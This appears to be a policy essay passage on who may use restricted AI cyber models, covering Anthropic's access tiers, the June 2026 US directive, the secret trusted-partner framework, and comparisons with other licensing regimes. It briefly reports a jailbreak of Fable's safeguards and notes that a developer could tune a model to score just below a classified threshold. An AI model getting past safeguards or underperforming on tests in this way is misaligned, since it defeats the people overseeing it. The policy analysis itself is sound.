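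Her access is limited, though. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. Without membership, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. The 46 blocked tasks don't mean that Defense Access fails defenders, because it is supposed to stop offensive work. But software makers sometimes doubt that a reported flaw is real, and a researcher who wants to build a full exploit to convince them may need a tier she can't join.

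She could register a company and apply for Red Team Access. Her past discoveries might not help, because the evidence has to be in the firm's own name.

A testing firm can qualify with any one of four credentials: an accreditation such as CREST, membership in an international association of security teams, authority to issue entries in CVE (the public catalogue of known software flaws), or a recent CVE entry that credits it with finding a flaw. The first three favour established firms, but the fourth depends more on skill, since a six-person firm could qualify by finding one flaw in a well-known program.

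Firms with none of these can apply by a separate route. They must have been registered for at least a year, advertise their services publicly and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. They also need a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A new firm therefore needs customers before it can offer them the best tools. This circular requirement is much less of an obstacle than the one in security clearances, because the firm can win customers and test their systems with other software in the meantime.

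The firm must also confirm that it has controls such as background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A bank probably has most of these already, so the fixed cost of setting them up falls mainly on small firms.

Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To use the model for customers, the firm must apply again for each service it sells. This takes about another week, so the firm waits about three weeks at best before it can use the model for paid work. Only its own staff may use the model, and customers receive finished reports.

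The bank's red team can apply mostly with documents the bank already has. The security section of the bank's annual report or a standard certificate can prove that it has a security program, and a redacted internal report can demonstrate the team's skill. If a smaller bank hires outside testers, the testing firm must submit its own application.

Specialized Access, which covers tests of systems such as those that handle transfers between banks, is the hardest for the bank to get. The bank must show that it has authority to test these systems and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let it do. Anthropic then reviews the application with the US government, and there is no target time for the review.

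Glasswing members could skip that application under an earlier October version of Anthropic's rules, which moved them to Specialized Access without a new approval for current models. JPMorganChase, a launch partner, should therefore have gone straight into the top tier, while a rival bank outside Glasswing would have had to apply. This is the clearest advantage in the rules for companies invited in April. The shortcut isn't necessarily careless, because Anthropic had already chosen those members for critical work.

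### Refusals, withdrawals and changing rules

A refused applicant keeps any lower tier of access that Anthropic has approved and can apply again after seven days. Reapplying is probably better than a slow appeal for someone who chose the wrong account or forgot a document, but it does little for someone who sent a complete application and thinks the reviewer was wrong, because the same company will decide again.

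Anthropic can also review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The company itself decides whether a violation occurred and what to do about it, whereas an American pathogen laboratory can appeal to an official with no commercial interest in the outcome.

Competition may partly make up for this, because a security firm that Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI. The second application will help less if both companies look for the same signs of trustworthiness.

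The rules themselves have changed quickly. In early October, Anthropic had a single target of seven business days for all applications and didn't yet accept products built on the model. It now has a separate target for most tiers and accepts some defensive products. The earlier version also gave reasons why Anthropic might refuse an organisation, including a risk that others could compel access and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. The current section on refusals omits these reasons. Frequent changes keep the rules from becoming rigid, but they leave applicants less sure of what they need to prove.

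### Are the companies kingmakers?

Axios argued in June that access to models had joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of advantage in cybersecurity. If so, the companies that sell the models can influence which security vendors succeed. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos six months before a competitor outside Glasswing could apply under the October rules. Membership also has advertising value. The security vendor Secure.com said its acceptance was "not a marketing badge", but announced it to potential customers in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*.

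A seller that cared only about profit would make predictable mistakes. It would admit an applicant if the profit from sales, *R*, exceeded the cost of reviewing the application, *c*, plus the seller's share, *s*, of the expected harm:

*R* > *c* + *s* × *p* × *H*

Suppose a review costs $500, the chance of a disaster from misuse (*p*) is 1 in 10,000, the damage (*H*) would be $50 million, and the seller would bear 20% of it through lawsuits and lost business. The expected harm is $5,000, of which the seller bears $1,000. The seller would admit any customer who would bring in more than $1,500 in profit, but the public gains only if the benefit (*B*) is more than $5,500.

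| Applicant | Profit to seller | Benefit to public | Profit-seeking seller | Public interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | Admits | Admit |
| Volunteer who maintains free software | $300 | $50,000 | Refuses | Admit |
| Vendor of a useless product | $20,000 | $2,000 | Admits | Refuse |

The list would be too strict for people with little money and too loose for wealthy customers. A volunteer would therefore see it as getting stricter, while someone worried about the vendor would see it as getting looser.

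The companies' rules don't follow this model closely. Anthropic admits people on ordinary personal plans, and in August it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI says that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. But Anthropic offered Mythos scans to its Enterprise customers weeks before individual researchers could apply for the model. Goodwill also has commercial value, so generosity towards volunteers is weak evidence about the companies' motives.

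None of this is capture in the usual sense. The lobbying that Axios reported came from organisations that wanted to get in, and there seems to be no public report of members trying to keep others out. Members had an opportunity to try, because Anthropic worked closely with them for several weeks before the June expansion, but the list still quadrupled.

### What the flaws found can tell us

The companies' best defence is that their members have found many flaws. Anthropic says Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Anthropic has so far rated more than 33,000 of these as critical or high severity. The figures come from Anthropic and a survey of some of its partners. The company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would mean over 600,000 flaws, but outsiders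 can't check that estimate.

They can check part of the open-source work. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since early September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic were known to have been used in attacks. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have reached them first.

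KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, argues part of this criticism misreads the ledger, which leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. CyberScoop's report supports this point. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than the entire ledger recorded as fixed.

The quality of the findings also seems to vary. In an early review, independent reviewers confirmed over 90% of 1,752 serious findings. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, judged that 19 of 25 reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner were not vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, and the scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

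Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, because finding flaws had become easier than dealing with them. If repairs are the bottleneck, admitting thousands more people who look for flaws would do less good than admitting people who can fix them. We can tell from the totals that members have used the model heavily, but not how much non-members would have added.

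To judge that, the public would need to know who still lacks access and why. Neither company appears to publish how many applications it receives, approves and refuses in each tier, how long applicants actually wait, or how often it withdraws access. Anthropic admits that Red Team reviews are running late but doesn't say by how much. Of the eight measures that usually help show which way a list is moving, the public can follow only changes to the item list with any confidence.

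Even if a refusal rate were published, it could overstate how many firms are kept out, because applicants can reapply every week. A firm refused three times and then approved would add three refusals and one approval, a refusal rate of 75%, even though it is now on the list.

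## Restricted AI models: lists shaped by the US government

Both the US government and the companies that sell restricted models have controlled who can use them. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, then took part in deciding who regained access to the stronger one. It lifted those restrictions within weeks, but as of early December it doesn't appear to have published the rules it wrote for later models. The public record shows officials using wide discretion over access, but there is much less evidence that established companies captured those officials.

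### What the June order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic first restricted Mythos. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

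Developers can then choose to ask whether a model is covered and to let officials examine it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. They can also choose to work with the government to select those partners, the organisations that get a model before its general release. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so an organisation that officials leave out can't sue under the order.

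Another passage directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Outsiders can judge the results against this aim, which a list made up mostly of large companies would fit badly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined. It also warned that a voluntary review could miss important models if major developers declined to take part.

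### Eighteen days

Ten days after the order, the government took a much stronger measure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that a directive on 12 June required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

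Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found one. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed mostly amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could do the same.

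In AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Stanford cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos says almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the shutdown. The government did not publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it knew something they didn't. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave some basis for the fear that foreign military intelligence might use them.

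The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters about particular foreign buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown found the legal theory new too. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

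The government then lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to hold back its own new model.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
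|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Meant for a limited group | Public | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations | No customers | About 20 customers |
| 30 June | No export licence needed | No export licence needed | Limited preview |
| 8 July | No export licence needed | No export licence needed | Reported approval for a broad launch |

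Mythos 5 came back for some users before Fable 5 did, even though it was more dangerous and had fewer safeguards, probably because it had an eligibility list. Officials could read through the names of a hundred or so American organisations, but Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

### Who kept access in June

Some of the earliest members of Anthropic's list kept their access after the shutdown. About 200 organisations, including the US government, had access to Mythos Preview, the version from April. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos were among those that kept it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the access it had reportedly gained only shortly before.

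Anthropic had said the directive would not affect its other models, so it is unclear whether ENISA lost access to the preview or to a newer version. Constantin concludes that the pattern followed the export rule rather than merit. That rule was stricter in one respect than the NIH's ban on institutions in six countries, because it also covered foreigners living and working in the United States.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June partly fixed this by exempting the foreign employees of trusted partners and of Anthropic. A French engineer at an approved American bank could then use Mythos 5, but Europe's cybersecurity agency needed a licence until the end of the month.

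### How an organisation becomes a trusted partner

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that trusted-partner status may be one of the things US companies want most, even though people outside the administration are confused about the program. Most of what they know comes from the June releases.

Anthropic described the approved users of Mythos 5 as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) cites a Reuters source who said there were more than 100 of them, including many Fortune 500 companies. It is unclear from this whether rural hospitals and community banks were also approved. The administration did not reveal how it vetted the organisations.

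It is also unclear how much OpenAI's customers depended on official approval. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, whereas AsiaOne reports that the administration approved them. If OpenAI needed officials' agreement, rather than just telling them whom it had chosen, it no longer controlled who got access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, evidently thought officials were doing more than being kept informed. He wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

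Reports in July described a more permanent arrangement. On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. Three days later, CNBC reported that officials were now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle would create a central body with the power to make those decisions. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

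The executive order gives the clearinghouse no such power. Its job under the order is to find flaws and get them fixed, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it similarly. CNBC relied on unnamed people, who may have been describing a plan that later changed. Since October, organisations have been able to apply directly to Anthropic for Mythos, which suggests that the company makes most of these decisions again. The government still helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier.

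No public document seems to explain whether an organisation can ask to become a trusted partner or has to wait for a developer to suggest it. Public documents also don't seem to explain which official decides, how long a decision takes, or what a refused organisation can do. By contrast, an American pathogen laboratory can look up most of this before it applies.

If developers have to put names forward, they act as sponsors, and their existing customers probably have the best chance of being listed. Newcomers would then face a problem similar to the one new companies face with security clearances, although an AI developer has less reason than a defence contractor to keep newcomers out, because newcomers are potential customers rather than rivals.

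### Rules that only invited companies have read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for voluntary reviews. The White House said it had met the deadline, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and went through the framework with companies on 4 August. AI Now Institute, a research group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there were no plans to publish the framework.

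Some of the contents leaked anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, which users can't download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, so a company with a complaint might struggle to find out who made the decision.

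In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called on the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and argues that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules.

The advantage is mostly time. Suppose it takes three months to build the secure environment and logging that reviewers expect. A company that read the framework in August could have been ready by November. A newcomer that learned the requirements only when its model was finished would have to launch three months late, or skip the review and risk objections.

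This probably doesn't hurt many companies yet. Any developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and Axios expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The firm with the most to lose is the next one to reach the frontier with a closed model, and only a few firms may be in that position.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret in mid-October, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. The White House's public efforts have moved to how AI companies control their own models. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation built around independent audits and internal controls. *Trump, AI CEOs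 sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

The accord gained deadlines in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the published deadlines concerns who gets access to a restricted model or how a refused organisation could appeal.

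### Is the system voluntary?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that three government steps together have much the same effect as a licence, though none amounts to one alone. The government now sets the standard a model has to meet, decides who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. Congress has passed no law that explicitly allows this. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion about the order.

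The argument depends heavily on the June directive. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, and Altman announced the change as "bad news". The think tank contends that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. A company would not normally need such approval under a voluntary system.

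A simple rule shows how a threat can change a voluntary request. A profit-seeking developer would agree to delay a launch if

*D* < *q* × *S*

Here *D* is the cost of the delay, *S* is the cost of a forced shutdown, and *q* is the developer's estimate of how much a refusal would raise the chance of a shutdown. Suppose a delay would cost $50 million and a shutdown $500 million. The developer would agree to the delay if *q* was above 10%. Before 12 June, it might reasonably have put *q* close to zero, because the Commerce Department had never restricted a model in this way. Afterwards 10% would have been easy to believe, so the request became much harder to refuse even though the wording of the order had not changed.

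But companies had other reasons to cooperate. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the leading labs wanted the government's help getting defensive tools to more defenders and hoped to avoid "more draconian steps". OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, saying that GPT-5.6 might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools.

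It is also not clear that a refusal would have made a shutdown more likely. Anthropic hadn't refused to cooperate before the directive, and it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before launch. The best evidence on licensing would be how officials treated a developer that turned down a request and released its model anyway. If they took no action, the system would look voluntary after all. There seems to be no public example of a developer doing this.

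Some critics accept that the government needs the power to stop a release. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress thinks restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. They mainly object that a company, or a user left off the list, has no published rule to cite and no independent body to complain to.

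### The administration's case

The White House denies running a general system of control. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", it wrote in a June post quoted by SecurityWeek, saying such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Labs would voluntarily share their most capable cyber models, and the government would use the time to strengthen its own defences and secure critical infrastructure.

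The danger was also urgent. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought this had alarmed people but conceded that the claim was partly true. Officials who believed that attackers could get past Fable's safeguards had good reason to act before holding a public consultation, which can take months.

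The government also withdrew the directive quickly, after 18 days, whereas commercial satellites spent about 14 years on the Munitions List before Congress allowed their removal. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass presented the two weeks of talks before the first release as diligent work to protect security while keeping America's lead in AI, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. But Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, so another developer in the same position would learn little from the case.

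Keeping the tests secret is fairly easy to defend. A published benchmark could reveal which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Campus Technology accepts that some secrecy may be unavoidable.

That reasoning doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners. Security clearances protect far more sensitive information, yet their criteria are public and applicants who are refused are told why. The government could likewise keep its hacking tests classified while publishing who may apply to be a trusted partner, what they have to show and when they can expect an answer. ISMS.online quotes the law firm Ropes & Gray, which notes that the criteria won't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. Officials may therefore not hear about a badly designed rule until it has shut someone out.

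### The exemption for open models

The framework reportedly exempts open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy. Axios adds that the text disclaims any restriction on open models once they are public.

There are two sensible reasons for this: open models were less capable than the best American closed ones, and nobody can reliably recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. But the second reason also supports reviewing open models before release, when officials could still act against a dangerous one. A 30-day review would make more difference for an open model than for a closed one, whose developer can change its safeguards or switch it off at any time.

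The exemption also affects how much the trusted-partner list matters, because small security firms and criminals who can't get onto the list can use open models instead. As open models get closer to the restricted ones in capability, the list does less to harm excluded firms or to protect everyone else.

The coalition's complaint is much weaker for open-source developers, at least while the exemption lasts, because they have less need to read a framework that doesn't apply to them. But they have to rely on leaks to know they are exempt, and officials could change an unpublished rule without telling them.

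### Discretion and capture are different problems

The open-model exemption is the most likely case of regulatory capture. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models, and Axios reports that he met Trump and Lutnick the week before officials presented the framework. Nvidia staff also attended the meetings about it. The exemption suits Nvidia, which sells chips to companies of every kind and would probably gain if more of them ran their own models.

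By Carpenter and Moss's test, this shows an opportunity and a motive, but not that Huang asked for the exemption or changed anyone's mind. An administration that dislikes regulation and fears losing to China might have chosen the exemption anyway. The exemption also loosens the rules, which helps competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most to gain from strict limits on everyone else.

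The case that incumbents are keeping others off the trusted-partner list is even weaker. Large companies read the framework first, and many Fortune 500 companies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. But officials may have picked these companies because they were familiar or because an attack on them would do the most damage. There is no public evidence that a member asked officials to exclude a rival.

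The June directive doesn't look like capture, because it took a leading AI company's newest products off the market. A report from another company helped prompt it, and a rival could in principle use such a report to hurt a competitor. But AsiaOne mentions Amazon's research on Fable, and Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer. If Amazon was the company that contacted officials, it had little to gain from a shutdown.

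The directive is much better evidence of political discretion. Officials sent a private letter to one company, Anthropic, didn't explain publicly what would satisfy them, and then allowed access for partners chosen on undisclosed grounds. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting the company. PBS quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who had warned when Trump signed the order that its broad discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with.

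The record shows that officials could reward friends and punish critics without anyone finding out, but not that they have done so. OpenAI had a contract with the Defense Department and still had to limit its launch, although it never had to withdraw a model from the public. Anthropic got both models back within three weeks. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials make one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other.

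Incumbents are safe on a captured list, where newcomers can expect trouble, but not on a discretionary one, as Anthropic found in June and as Samsung and SK Hynix had found when they lost their approved status for exports to China. Testing for capture would mean comparing equally qualified applicants with and without ties to existing members, while testing for political favouritism would mean comparing applicants with different relations to the administration. Both tests would need a record of who applied and what officials decided, and no such record is public.

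Keeping officials away from industry might reduce capture, but it would not stop them from favouring their political allies. Discretion can also lead to capture over time. When no published rule decides who gets access, companies have good reason to lobby officials privately, and large companies are better placed to do so. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic held daily talks with the government during the shutdown. The company's co-founder Tom Brown also met Lutnick in person. A start-up in the same position would probably have waited much longer for a meeting.

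## Which rules kept lists open and gatekeepers independent

Published rules leave less room for private lobbying, but a regime can have many good rules and still admit few newcomers. The rules with the best evidence behind them change what happens when officials do nothing. For example, an independent reviewer's advice may take effect unless officials agree to reject it. Rules that only call for a review or set a target date have usually had much less effect.

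| | Pathogen laboratories | Export controls | Security clearances | US data enclaves | Anthropic's cyber list | US trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | Yes, but broad for blocked buyers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can apply without a sponsor | Yes, for laboratories | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Time limits | Target for inspection reports | Long waits in hard cases | Targets, but long waits | 12 or 24 weeks | Targets, some missed | None published |
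| Appeal | To the health secretary | Blocked buyers can ask for removal | For people | To officials at the same agency | None described | None published |
| Scheduled review or expiry | Item list every two years, certificates every three | Yearly for some buyers' licences | Company clearance ends with its classified work | Approval covers one project | None stated | None published |
| Gatekeeper's stake | Its parent agencies own some laboratories | Trade talks affect decisions | None, but sponsors may be competitors | Gains from useful research | Sells access | Political discretion |
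| Tiers | Two | By goods, buyer and country | Several | Controls on place and results | Three | None published |
| Published statistics | Yearly, with refusals | Yearly totals | Partial and unreliable | Applications and waits | None on refusals | None |
| Outcome | Few refusals, very few newcomers | Computer limits loosened, buyer lists tightened | New people get in, new companies struggle | Widened, but some agencies paused | Widened quickly, with unequal tiers | Access changed abruptly |

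The pathogen program has most of these features, yet it gained only about two laboratories a year between 2016 and 2024. Anthropic's list widened much faster, even though it had no appeals process or published refusal figures, probably in part because the company earns money from the people it admits. The six regimes differ in too many ways to show what any one rule did. Changes within a single regime are better evidence, and so are occupational licences, drug approvals and United Nations sanctions, where researchers have more cases to study.

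### Open applications and published criteria

A sponsorship rule can give incumbents control over entry even if they have no influence on the gatekeeper. Letting applicants apply without a sponsor removes that control.

The best comparison is within the American clearance system, where new people find sponsors much more easily than new companies do. Together with DARPA's sponsorship pilot, this is moderately good evidence that the sponsorship requirement keeps some qualified companies out, although DARPA picked companies that looked promising.

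When anyone can apply, officials have to deal with everyone who is curious. DARPA handled this by asking for a short proposal, which took a serious company little effort and gave officials a way to choose among applicants.

Publishing eligibility criteria seems to change little on its own. The clearance rule that officials used against gay people was public for decades, and start-ups can read the sponsorship rule that keeps them out. The argument for publishing criteria is that applicants can judge their own chances, so fewer qualified people stay away, and that outsiders can compare decisions with the rules.

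Opening a list may also take a court ruling, as it did for hair braiders in Utah. The state required braiders to hold a cosmetology or barber licence, which took 2,000 hours of training. The state board refused to let a woman who had learned traditional braiding in Sierra Leone work without one. In 2012 a federal judge ruled the requirement unconstitutional because the training had so little to do with braiding (Thornton and Timmons 2015, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics journal). Utah's legislature exempted braiders the next year.

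The published rule gave her something specific to challenge, but only a court ruling changed it. Opinion was also shifting, since Illinois had loosened its own rule in 2010, before that ruling. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons, 2021) counted seven states that still required braiders to have a cosmetology or barber licence, down from most states ten years earlier.

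Applicants can also game published criteria. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with one recent credit for finding a software flaw, so a weak firm might look for an easy flaw to qualify. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that matching a listed profile doesn't guarantee approval. The warning makes gaming harder but leaves honest applicants less certain. A better defence is to publish what applicants must prove and keep secret only the tests that would lose their value if people prepared for them.

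### Deadlines need penalties and staff

A gatekeeper who doesn't decide can avoid the blame for a bad approval and most of the blame for a refusal. A deadline should make this harder if missing it has consequences for the gatekeeper.

The FDA is the best-studied example. For two decades before 1992 it faced no time constraint on reviewing new drugs. Congress then introduced deadlines and charged drug companies fees to pay for more staff. The deadlines eventually became six months for the most valuable drugs and ten months for most others.

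Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA's approvals began to pile up just before the deadlines. Drugs it approved at the last minute later had more safety problems, including severe warnings and market withdrawals. Data from the agency's advisory committees suggested that the rush might cut short the final discussions about labels and managing risks.

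Difficult drugs might take longer to review and cause more problems whatever the deadline. *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputes the study. There is strong evidence that deadlines with penalties change the timing of decisions, but the evidence that they make decisions worse is less certain. Carpenter didn't want to abandon deadlines, but he told the Harvard Gazette that other mechanisms might combine speed with rigour better.

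The fees also make it hard to know how much of any gain in speed came from the deadlines. Suppose a gatekeeper has enough staff to review 80 applications a year and receives 100. A deadline doesn't add reviewers, so the existing staff must spend 20% less time on each application, turn some away unread or miss the deadline. In 2025 several American statistical agencies stopped processing applications even though the common process set limits of 12 or 24 weeks.

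The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a report on how agencies write rules, distinguishes non-binding time frames, hard deadlines, and deadlines with penalties. A person harmed by delay can sue only if the law requires the agency to act. The targets for security clearances and Anthropic's tiers are closest to non-binding time frames, so applicants can't do much when a decision is late.

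A stronger deadline could backfire when the technology is dangerous. An official who fears a disaster and runs out of time may refuse a good applicant rather than approve a risky one, and that mistake won't show up in any count of accidents. One way to avoid rushing the hardest decisions is to give applicants limited or interim access while they wait. Anthropic gives applicants for its higher tiers any lower tier they already qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application, and many people start government work on interim approvals.

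### Appeals that change the default

The UN Security Council's sanctions lists offer the best evidence on independent appeals. They name people and organisations whose assets governments must freeze or whose travel they must block. Those listed appeal to be removed, as with the American list of blocked buyers.

The Council added many suspected terrorists to its sanctions list after September 2001 without giving them a good way to object. One of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, won a challenge at the European Court of Justice in 2008. If Europe stopped enforcing the sanctions, other countries might have done the same, so the Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests to be removed from its main counter-terrorism list. People on its other lists had to use the Focal Point, an office that forwarded their requests without judging them.

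*Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) describes how the Ombudsperson meets the listed person, gathers information from governments and recommends whether to remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all 15 Council members agree to reject it, which they have never done.

Reversing the default outcome of a vote can matter more than persuading most of the voters. Suppose removal from the list needed all 15 Council members to agree, and each independently had a 90% chance of supporting it. The chance of removal would be 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. Now suppose the Ombudsperson recommends removal and the Council can reject that advice only unanimously. Even if each member has only a 10% chance of supporting removal, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. Real governments influence one another,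 so the actual probabilities would differ.

The committee granted removal in 71 of 102 completed cases and refused it in 31, according to the Ombudsperson's report to the United Nations (2024). Some of those people might have been removed anyway, because officials had added names in a hurry after 2001 and European courts were threatening to intervene.

The Focal Point had received 124 requests by March 2024, but its success rate would be a poor comparison. The figures from the United Nations (2024) include repeat requests from the same people, and governments sometimes got a name removed separately while a request was pending.

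Lawsuits are a better comparison. Biersteker and van den Herik found that all 13 legal challenges that courts concluded between 2017 and 2023 came from people or organisations on lists the Ombudsperson doesn't cover. Those lists held 61% of the names in 2025. If their share had been the same throughout and every name had been equally likely to lead to a lawsuit, the chance of all 13 coming from those lists would have been 0.61¹³, about 1 in 600. This is partly because some courts tell people to try the Ombudsperson first, which also suggests that judges consider it a real remedy.

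This is the strongest evidence for any feature in the table, but it comes from a blacklist. An applicant who has never been on an eligibility list may have less to show a reviewer than someone officials have accused of something specific.

Many appeals offer much less. At the American statistical agencies, for example, the consensus rule still favours refusal. All four people who appealed to the pathogen program in 2024 lost, but this isn't good evidence that its appeals are useless, because its criteria are mostly matters of fact, such as a serious conviction, and few people may have had grounds to win.

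An appeal also helps when the gatekeeper has made a mistake. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher complained that OpenAI's cyber program had rejected an application even though the identity check succeeded. Anthropic had verified the same person, and OpenAI's support staff reportedly had no way to pass the problem on. One complaint can't show how common this is, but OpenAI's June help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, explained how to apply and described no appeal process.

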